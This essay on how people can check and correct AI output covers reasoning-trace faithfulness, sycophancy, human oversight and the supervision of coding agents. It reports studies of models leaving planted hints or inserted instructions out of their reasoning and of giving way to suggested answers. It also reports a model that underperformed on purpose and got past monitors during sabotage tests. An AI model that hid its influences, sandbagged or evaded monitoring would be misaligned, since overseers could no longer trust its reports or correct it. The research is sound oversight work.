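People who already knew the answer did best when they saw only the AI's answer, probably because they could compare it with their own. Reading a trace or an argument may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgment. People who were less sure did better with a trace or an argument to read, including those who said they couldn't solve the problem at all. That is a little surprising if traces help only people who can check them. Perhaps people who can't solve a problem can still notice when the reasoning for a wrong answer is muddled. Some of these groups were very small, especially among people who knew the answer, so the differences may not appear in a larger study.

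The most favourable result for language-model explanations comes from *LLM4Trust* (2026), in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another. With a model's step-by-step explanations, their accuracy was 29 per cent higher and their confidence 25 per cent higher. If most of the explanations led to the right answer, people could have improved this much simply by following them.

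How easily readers can spot an error also depends on what kind it is. To notice a contradiction, they must read both sentences and remember the first, which is easier in four steps than in four hundred. They can find an invented detail by checking the source. They can notice an omission only if they already have some idea of what should be there. In the vehicle task, the map gave the planner a list of weather symbols to look for, but most requests to a chatbot come with no such list.

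If the planner writes down rain, fuel and daylight before she opens the reasoning, she can search a long trace for each of them in a few seconds. If the word "rain" is missing, she has a good reason to check the forecast, though finding it wouldn't prove that the timetable allows for rain. None of these studies tested this way of reading. Most measured what people do when they start at the top with no question in mind, which is probably how most users read a trace, if they read it.

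## Questioning the model and testing its account

If the planner finds no mention of rain in the model's reasoning, or has no reasoning to read, she can question the model. Most people would ask "why?", "are you sure?" or "what is your source?" A chatbot will usually reply, but the reply may reveal little about where the first answer came from.

### Plausible, valid and faithful reasons

A reason is *plausible* if it sounds sensible, *valid* if the conclusion follows from it, and *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. A reason can be plausible and valid without being faithful. Suppose the model writes that the coast will be dry, so Plan A's time of 20 minutes needs no adjustment. This is plausible and valid, but the forecast may be wrong, and the model may have picked Plan A for some other reason.

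An unfaithful reason can still support a correct answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled looking up the rough sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the lookup. A user can still check the sum by the method the model described: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9, so the answer is 95.

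A faithful reason can also reveal a bad process. Suppose the planner mentions in passing that her manager likes Plan A, and the model's reasoning gives this as the reason for recommending it. If the manager's preference did decide the answer, the account is accurate, and it gives her a good reason to ignore the recommendation. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the reasoning in a faithful account must also be correct, but in cases like this one it is useful to judge faithfulness and correctness separately.

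People can't tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which users who saw one response at a time rated unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as faithful ones. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer.

### Planting a hint

The usual test goes like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
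2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40 per cent. The rate excludes the other 70 answers because the hint didn't visibly change them.

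Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They ordered the answer options so that the right one was always in the same position in the prompt's examples. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often chose the option in that position, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks, and their explanations never mentioned the position.

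In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models trained to reason at length before answering six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and similar hints. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent between models, and they also depended on the hint:

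| What the hint claimed | Changed answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

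These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The hosting company may also have updated the model.

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on how it is judged. The figures in the table come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which first searched for phrases such as "professor believes", gave 97.3 per cent for the professor hint instead of 53.9. It also ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models rather than seventh. A single published faithfulness rate is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust a particular model's account.

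A hint may also appear in the reasoning but not in the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 per cent, words from the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. Someone reading only the answers would therefore have seen no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. This isn't necessarily concealment, because an answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. But most users of commercial chatbots see only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning.

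### Influences the user didn't type

In most of these tests, the hint is part of the question. But a chatbot connected to the planner's email could learn her manager's preference without her mentioning it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models, including some of the largest available.

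The researchers asked the models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They also gave the models evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. Sometimes the evidence was a plain summary ("explicit"), and sometimes it was raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the view. When the answer matched the user's view, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to that view.

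Every model recorded this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when it had to infer the view. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points.

Some matches may be coincidences, because each question had two main sides and only 43 to 58 per cent of answers matched the user's view. If evidence from a tool influenced the models less, more of the matches would be coincidences, and there would be no decision to record. This could explain part of the 77-point gap, but probably not all of it. Even so, a planner who has connected a chatbot to her email can't assume that its reasoning will show which messages affected the answer.

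Developers also worry about *monitorability*, or how well someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

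OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But according to Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, monitorability also fell on the company's standard evaluations, which include conditions with no pressure to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of monitorability as "significantly lower" for most output lengths.

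These tests are about catching misbehaviour, so they don't show that Astra's reasoning is a worse guide to ordinary factual mistakes. But they are a reason not to assume that more capable models will give more informative accounts. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning.

### Do reasoning traces explain answers?

Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace is not enough to explain an answer. They cite the evidence from planted hints. They also point out that a language model does many computations in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of sentences, so it must leave some of the computation out.

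The sentences in a reasoning trace also don't always affect the answer. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct length, 13, without noting the change. In another, researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answers 12. Barez and colleagues would keep traces as a way of communicating, but want other evidence before anyone treats them as an account of how the model works.

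Some researchers reply that a trace can be useful without being faithful. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine that a doctor can verify. The trace would help the doctor check this diagnosis, but not predict which patients the model will misdiagnose.

Another reply is that an account that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At least 80 per cent of the traces failed the hint test. But in many conditions, replacing the trace with three dots changed more than a fifth of the answers, so those traces did affect the result.

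Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question. For one model given the professor hint, the chance that at least one trace in 16 acknowledged the hint was close to 90 per cent. They take this as a sign that the model was compressing its account rather than misrepresenting it. This is less reassuring for a user who sees only one trace, because even a 13 per cent chance of acknowledgement in each trace would give a chance of about 89 per cent across 16 traces (1 − 0.87¹⁶). For hints in the metadata or the formatting, generating more traces hardly helped.

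The most promising defence of traces is that they have to contain the model's reasoning when the model can't do a task without writing out the steps. Emmons and colleagues (2025) made this case, and argued that in the failed hint tests the model could have settled on an answer first and justified it afterwards. If they are right, the planner could learn more from the trace for a long route calculation than from the trace for a simple choice between two vehicles.

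Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this claim on hard problems such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's records. They removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still gave the right diagnosis. From this they calculated the smallest share of right answers that the fact must have influenced:

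minimum share influenced = (right with the fact − right without it) ÷ right with the fact

For example, if the model is right 50 per cent of the time when given the patient's sex and 40 per cent of the time without it, the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the right answers. A trace that reported the main influences on the model's answers would use the patient's sex at least that often.

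They then looked only at cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the right answers from Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, and a note about thyroxine treatment influenced at least 24 per cent. The written reasoning almost never used either fact. Yet further tests suggested that the facts mostly influenced the answer through the written reasoning, rather than directly at the end.

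So even when a task requires written steps, the trace can omit something that affected the result. The planner's route calculation might show every leg of the journey but leave out the manager's preference. Bürger and colleagues suspect that an influence would appear in the trace if it required long reasoning of its own, but they haven't tested this. The largest model they tried had 31 billion parameters, so omission rates may differ in the largest commercial models.

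### Asking why

A trace at least comes before the answer, but when the planner asks "why?" afterwards, the model replies to a conversation that already contains the answer. The most likely reply is an argument for that answer, whether or not the argument helped produce it. The description of carrying the one in 36 + 59 was this kind of reply.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a way to test such replies against a real reason that the researchers supplied themselves. They insert a sentence into the model's reasoning instructing it to leave something out, for example to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientists have misused his name. They then check whether the model discloses this reason. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning affected the models' outputs, but the models tended not to disclose it.

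Asking "why?" can still be useful if the planner treats the reply as a list of claims to check. Specific questions make the claims easier to check. She can look up the answer to "Which forecast did you use, and for what time?", but "Why is Plan A better?" may only get a general argument. She can also ask what would change the answer. If the reply is that Plan B would be better with more than 4 minutes of rain delay, she can do the calculation herself, or give the model a 6-minute delay and see whether its recommendation changes.

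### Asking whether the model is sure

"Are you sure?" looks like a request to check the answer, but it also hints that the answer is wrong. Young describes research by Sharma and colleagues in which five AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested. This tendency to agree with the user is called *sycophancy*. In Young's tests, the professor's supposed opinion switched the answer to a particular wrong option in about a third of runs (2,034 of 5,976). A user who writes "I think it's Plan B" may have a similar effect.

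When a model backs down, it therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its answer was wrong. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right. After a challenge, it withdraws 24 of the right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

| After "are you sure?" | First answer right | First answer wrong | Chance the first answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps its answer | 56 | 8 | 88% |
| The model withdraws its answer | 24 | 12 | 67% |

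The withdrawn answers were wrong more often than the others, so the challenge gives the planner some information. But two-thirds of them were right. If she always took the final answer, she would have only 68 right answers out of 100, even if every withdrawn wrong answer were corrected. She would do better to keep the first answers and treat a withdrawal as a sign to look for outside evidence.

If a model were equally likely to withdraw a right answer and a wrong one when questioned, its reply would be no evidence of whether the answer was right. Users are unlikely to know these rates for the model they use, and the next update could change them. It is probably better to ask the model to check a particular figure, without suggesting that the figure is wrong or offering a replacement.

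### Asking how confident it is

Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage avoids suggesting that its answer is wrong, but the percentage may be misleading. Palod and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that language models often give confidence levels that are too high, especially on tasks that need specialised knowledge. Users are also least able to spot mistakes on those tasks.

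Users may also overestimate the model's confidence in an answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and researchers can use these probabilities to estimate its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared the model's confidence with users' confidence in its answers. According to Palod and colleagues, users overestimated how accurate the answers were when they read the model's default explanations. If the model's confidence is 60 per cent but the explanation leads the planner to infer 85 per cent, she may skip a check she would otherwise have made.

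More cautious wording could narrow this gap, since people in the experiment by Sun and colleagues followed advice less often when the reasoning sounded uncertain. But if every answer begins with "I may be wrong, but", people might reject more good advice as well as bad, or stop noticing the phrase. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Bo and colleagues that compared several ways to curb reliance on language models. The methods reduced overreliance but did not make people better at relying on the model when they should.

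Sources and inconsistencies seem more useful. Kim and colleagues (2025), also cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. A planner can ask for a source or look for an inconsistency herself.

### Checking one answer

Suppose the planner asks whether a vehicle can go out in a 22-knot wind. The model says yes, because the limit is 25 knots for hulls over 5 metres and this hull is 6 metres long. (The vehicle and its limits are invented.)

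She starts by *asking for a source she can check*, with a document title and page number. The model cites page 41 of the operating manual. This gives her somewhere to look, but it is not yet evidence for the answer, because a language model can generate a convincing reference to a page that doesn't exist. A vague reply, such as "standard marine guidelines", wouldn't show that the answer is wrong, but she would have to find a source herself.

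Then she *opens the source*. If page 41 gives the limit as 20 knots, she can reject the answer. If it gives 25, she should read the surrounding text, because the next page might lower the limit for vehicles towing sonar equipment, which would make the answer wrong for this mission even though the quotation was accurate. She also needs to check that the manual is current and covers her vehicle. Opening the source can't show that the model used it, since the model may have found the reference after arriving at its answer, but she doesn't need to know that for this one decision.

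If the manual settles the question, she can stop. The remaining steps are more useful when she can't find a good source or wants to know whether to rely on the model for similar questions.

She can *ask afresh in a new conversation*, giving the wind speed and hull length but not the earlier answer. Leaving it out matters because Young's models sometimes switched to a wrong option when told they had chosen it before. She should also turn off any memory or email access, which could influence both conversations in the same way.

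Getting the same answer twice is only weak evidence that it is right, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. A different answer is a strong warning that the first may be wrong. Suppose again that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that the model repeats 76 of these and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. When the two answers agree, the first is right 84 per cent of the time, up from 80 per cent before she asked again. When they differ, the first is right only 40 per cent of the time.

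Finally, she can *change one input* and see whether the answer changes as the stated reason implies. According to the model's explanation, hull length decides the limit, so she asks the same question about a 4-metre hull. If the answer is still yes, with the same limit, the stated rule probably didn't produce the first answer. The 6-metre vehicle may still be safe to send out, but she shouldn't use the rule to predict the model's answers about other vehicles.

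If the answer changes to no, the result fits the stated reason but doesn't prove it. The model may treat any short hull as risky, whatever the manual says, and other facts may also have influenced the answer. She can test for other influences by restoring the 6-metre hull and removing something that shouldn't matter, such as a remark that her manager wants the vehicle out today. If the answer then changes from yes to no, the remark influenced it and the model's account left that out.

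One changed answer could also be chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Bürger and colleagues generated at least 1,000 responses to estimate each probability, and even that showed only how often a fact mattered, not whether it had influenced a particular response. The planner might manage ten responses with the remark and ten without it. If eight answers are yes with the remark and five without it, the difference could easily be random, while a difference of ten to none would be hard to dismiss as chance. She can therefore detect an influence that controls the answer but will miss one that changes it only occasionally. For a single question about wind limits, checking the manual is much quicker.

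## Correcting the output and stopping a running agent

Suppose the planner opens the manual and finds that the wind limit is 20 knots, not 25, so the vehicle shouldn't go out. She needs the authority to keep it in harbour and enough time to do so before it leaves. If the timetable and the crew list assume that the vehicle will sail, she also needs a way to change them, as well as the sentence about the wind limit. She then has to check the revised plan, because a correction can fail or cause another problem.

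Any of these can be missing. A junior planner may need a signature from a manager who has gone home, or the vehicle may already be at sea. The software may let her accept or reject the plan but not change the limit it used. A revised plan may give the limit as 20 knots on the first page but still schedule the vehicle to go out in 22 knots on the second.

The planner can also be wrong. If she opened the manual for an older vehicle, her correction replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so human oversight can introduce errors as well as miss them.

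### Call workers who received wrong scores

Workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to "screen in" (send for investigation). In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The score estimated how likely the children were to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. When the score for removal was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

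The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which made some of the scores wrong, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined what workers had done with the faulty ones. Their data covered 11,802 referrals.

| What the worker saw | Cases screened in |
|---|---|
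| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, lower than it should have been | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers were less likely to follow the mandatory label when it was wrong, even though they needed approval to override it. They were also about twice as likely to investigate a middling case if its true score was higher than the one shown. They were worse at discounting scores that were too high, with no clear sign that they did so outside the highest range.

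More than half of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label still led to an investigation. Some of these families probably needed one, because a caller can describe something alarming about a family whose records look unremarkable. The recalculated score is a prediction, so a decision that departs from it isn't necessarily wrong. The results of the investigations are better evidence of whether a decision was right. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, and to 15 per cent of the others.

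The workers had plenty besides the score to base their decisions on. They had heard the call, which the score didn't take into account. They could look up the correct records, including those the glitch had turned into zeros. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Reasons might have exposed the glitch, or might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

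It isn't clear that workers noticed anything wrong with particular scores. Someone who relied mainly on the call and the records, and gave the score only a little weight, would have made much the same decisions. Workers didn't ignore the tool, since they investigated 71 per cent of the highest-risk cases after it arrived, up from 58 per cent before. But nothing in the study suggests that they identified the glitch, and the database kept producing wrong scores while they corrected individual decisions.

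### Overrides that do harm

Governments often require a person to review what an algorithm recommends. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for this. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some leave the final decision to a person, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, which most of the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

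His evidence includes errors in both directions. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people. Studies also found that judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. In Allegheny County, however, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the call workers' willingness to follow the tool widened racial gaps.

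It can be hard to say whether a particular detention was a mistake, because judges have to weigh things that a risk score leaves out. Treating people with the same score differently by race is much harder to defend. That disparity also shows why the number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight. Under some of the guidance Green reviewed, decisions may count as fully automated if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often. Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no decisions and is wrong on 5 cases in 100, and a reviewer feels obliged to disagree with it on 20. Even if she finds all five errors, she also reverses 15 right decisions, leaving 85 cases right compared with 95 without her.

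Green also thinks these policies do harm by making people feel safe about using a faulty algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the frontline worker who approved the output, even though her managers chose the system and decided how much time she had. Before an agency could use an algorithm, he would require it to publish evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the planned oversight works, and to get approval after a public review.

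The Allegheny study, which Green cites as an exception, shows that trained people can resist bad scores when they have independent information and are free to disagree. This is consistent with Green's argument, because a policy that requires only a human reviewer guarantees neither condition. But the study does count against the stronger claim that human review can't protect anyone. Agencies could test whether their own workers resist bad scores by including some wrong ones in a trial, instead of waiting for a glitch.

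Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start date to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

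The Act therefore deals with authority and the means to stop a system. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, because training about it reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka and colleagues' simulated flights.

### Changing the answer, the request or a step

Someone using a generative model can usually do more than accept or reject the output. The planner could *edit the result* by moving the vehicle's departure from 9:00 to 11:00, when the wind will have dropped. This is quick and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. But the arrival time, fuel stops and crew shifts are still based on a 9:00 start, and she has to find each one herself.

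She could *restate the request*, telling the model that the limit is 20 knots and asking for a new plan. The model may update everything that depends on the limit, but she has to compare the two versions or check the whole plan again in case it changed other parts.

Or she could *edit an intermediate step*. If the software lists "wind limit: 25 knots" among its assumptions, she can change the number and have the software redo the steps after it. This is the most attractive option when the plan depends on the listed assumption. If the list is only a plausible account that the model wrote alongside the plan, changing it may not have the effect she expects.

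### Correcting a classifier through its explanations

If a system is simple enough, its developer can make sure that editing the explanation changes the system. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) did this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages into two topics, hockey and baseball, by the words they contained. It showed each word it used as a pair of bars, one per topic. Users could drag the bars up or down and add or remove words.

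The classifier estimated how typical a word was of a topic roughly like this:

typicality = (times the word appeared in the topic + v) ÷ (all words in the topic + the total of all the v's)

Here v is normally 1 for every word, which stops a word that hasn't appeared yet from getting a score of zero. Dragging a bar up increases v, as if the classifier had seen the word more often. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, and "goalie" accounts for 2 of 100 word appearances in hockey messages and 1 of 100 in baseball messages. Its typicality is 3/110 for hockey and 2/110 for baseball, so the word counts 1.5 times as strongly towards hockey as towards baseball. If the user raises v for hockey to 10, the hockey figure becomes 12/119, and the word counts about 5.5 times as strongly towards hockey.

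A correction like this would weaken as the classifier learned from more messages. With ten times as many messages in the same proportions, "goalie" would count only about 2.7 times as strongly towards hockey. EluciDebug therefore adjusted v to keep the user's correction in proportion. It also marked every prediction that had just changed and offered unlimited undo, so users could see what a correction had done and reverse it.

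In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. Forty used the full prototype, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages as hockey or baseball. People with explanations scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how the classifier worked. Their classifiers averaged 0.85 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 for the others. They labelled 47 messages on average, while the others labelled 182.

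The advantage depended on restricting the classifier to a few words, ten at the start. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the people who only labelled messages did better, at 0.94 compared with 0.87 for those who corrected the explanations. Each correction made through the explanations improved the classifier more, but the labelling group made many more corrections in the same half hour. Correcting a system through its explanations is therefore most useful when examples are scarce. It may not be worth the extra effort for sorting email, where people can label a message with one click.

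### Editable steps in data analysis

Software can ask a language model to write down its assumptions, let the user edit them, and have the model work from the edited version, even though the model has no bar to drag for "wind limit". *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared two such tools with an ordinary chat interface. One showed assumptions and code for one step at a time. The other divided the whole job into three phases: assumptions, a plan and code. Users could edit any part in both tools.

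Each of the 18 participants solved two problems with each tool. The researchers had chosen problems on which the AI, without help, always made two mistakes. For example, when asked for the five highest-rated Nivea products, it overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean up the ratings column. Participants knew they were responsible for finding and fixing mistakes. If they said they were finished when a mistake remained, the experimenter gave them a hint and they continued.

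| | Chat | One step at a time | Three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems not solved in 15 minutes, of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time | 9.1 min | 9.8 min | 11.0 min |

People felt more in control with the editable tools and found mistakes easier to fix and results easier to verify. But time and the number of hints did not differ significantly, and too few people failed for success rates to be compared. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the feeling of control and not control itself. With 18 people, they could also have missed a real benefit, since the difference in hints did favor the editable tools.

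The most worrying result is that participants said they had finished when a mistake remained. This happened 31 times over 108 attempts, and with all three tools. The participants analysed data with code, were looking for errors and had often already fixed one. If the experimenter had not checked their repairs, they would have left with a wrong answer.

The editable tools also created a new problem. When someone changed an early step, the software regenerated everything after it and discarded any edits to later steps. One participant discovered this only after losing an edit, and others began to avoid changing early steps. One participant suggested that the software should highlight the parts that a change made invalid and let the user decide what to redo. The planner could then change the wind limit and see which departures it affected, without losing the crew list she had just corrected.

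Some participants preferred chat anyway. One said he could predict the effect of a new prompt but not the effect of changing an assumption. Many wanted to correct small faults directly in the code, which the chat version didn't allow.

### Finding the step that needs changing

Editing an early step helps only if the user picks the right one. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make the right step easier to pick by having a model write its reasoning as self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and result. A user who finds a mistake comments on that step, and the model keeps the steps before it and rewrites the rest.

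In the experiment, 80 people checked a model's answers to four maths word problems. Two of the answers were wrong. Participants could give feedback on any answer they thought was wrong and then check the new version. Those who saw the structured steps rated them easier to use than ordinary step-by-step reasoning (6.09 versus 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 versus 5.43).

People who saw structured steps judged 62 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 68 per cent for people who saw ordinary reasoning. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Among people who recognised at least one mistake, feedback corrected 36 per cent of the wrong answers with structured steps and 60 per cent with ordinary reasoning. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second comparison involved only 37 people.

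However, only 13 of the 37 people with structured steps recognised any mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning. This gap could also be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that the structure helped people find errors. The structured answers were about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that this length may have cancelled out the benefits.

Software can also search for the faulty step. ReasonDiag, the system presented in *When the Chain Breaks*, splits a long reasoning trace into sentences and identifies which sentences depend on others. It checks factual claims against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. A diagram then marks suspected errors in red, along with the later steps that rely on them.

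One participant, a maths student, started from the final answer of a 97-step trace and followed the red lines back to a subtraction where the model had not borrowed from the thousands column. Tracing the error back matters for repair because correcting only the final number leaves the faulty subtraction in place, and any other result that depends on it stays wrong.

On 13 hand-checked traces, ReasonDiag found an average of 80 per cent of the errors, but only about 31 per cent of the sentences it marked were wrong. Its designers chose to accept false alarms to miss fewer errors. This is reasonable if people examine each mark, but a user who finds that seven marks in ten are mistaken may stop looking at them. Sixteen people who tried the system rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The evaluation had no comparison group reading plain text, so it can't show that the diagrams helped. Some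 users also complained that ReasonDiag marked errors but did not help fix them.

### Reviewing an agent's plan

An AI agent is a model that takes actions as well as writing text. It may edit files, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. Supervising an agent is more like the seabed operator's job than the planner's choice between two vehicles, because the agent keeps working while the person watches.

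The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each request set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100.

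A user can also step in before an agent acts, by reviewing its plan. According to Hyrax, a blog that relays Anthropic's data, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to take a single action. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve individual requests without much scrutiny.

That is plausible, but people could reject plans more often than requests to act even if they read both equally well. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it because she prefers a different design. A request to run a routine test gives her little to object to. A high rejection rate for plans therefore shows that people use plan review to direct the work, but not how many errors they find. An agent can also issue a harmful or incorrect command while following a plan that was sound.

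### Why approval prompts catch so little

By default, Claude Code used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites a 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that reviewing had become a habit.

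The approval rate alone can't show whether people are reading the commands they approve. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. A test has to include commands that people ought to refuse. In the test that Hyrax describes, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

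This fits the earlier rule for when to check, because after 50 harmless requests, the next is probably harmless too. A single command can also be hard to judge without knowing what came before. Deleting a folder, for example, may be routine tidying or may remove the only copy of the client's data.

If one command in 500 is dangerous and a user stops 13.6 per cent of these, she has to answer about 3,700 prompts for each dangerous command she stops. At five seconds per prompt, that takes about five hours. Saving a customer database might be worth five hours, but if she stops only 5 per cent, each dangerous command she stops takes nearly 14 hours. Asking only about actions that could do serious damage would give her fewer prompts and a better reason to read them.

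Anthropic instead gave most of the job to a classifier, a program that decides which commands to block. Hightower (2026) reports that this "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans from 14 August 2026. In the same test, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and did no worse in long sessions. These are the company's own figures, published to support its product change, and a catch rate doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, but the gap is still large. The 11 per cent it missed are harder for users to deal with than before, because nothing now prompts them to look.

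### Interrupting and undoing

Without prompts, the user has to notice a problem and stop the agent herself. Many experienced users had chosen to work this way before the default changed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Learn Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an unofficial summary of the same study, says this share rises to over 40 per cent with experience. Interruptions also rise, from 5 to 9 per cent of turns.

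So experienced users seem to give approval less often and interrupt more. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of inspecting every action. But people also have more occasion to interrupt an agent that doesn't pause for approval, and those who stay for hundreds of sessions may have differed from other users from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that some users may have changed the default settings to suit their preferences as they learned the product. These figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

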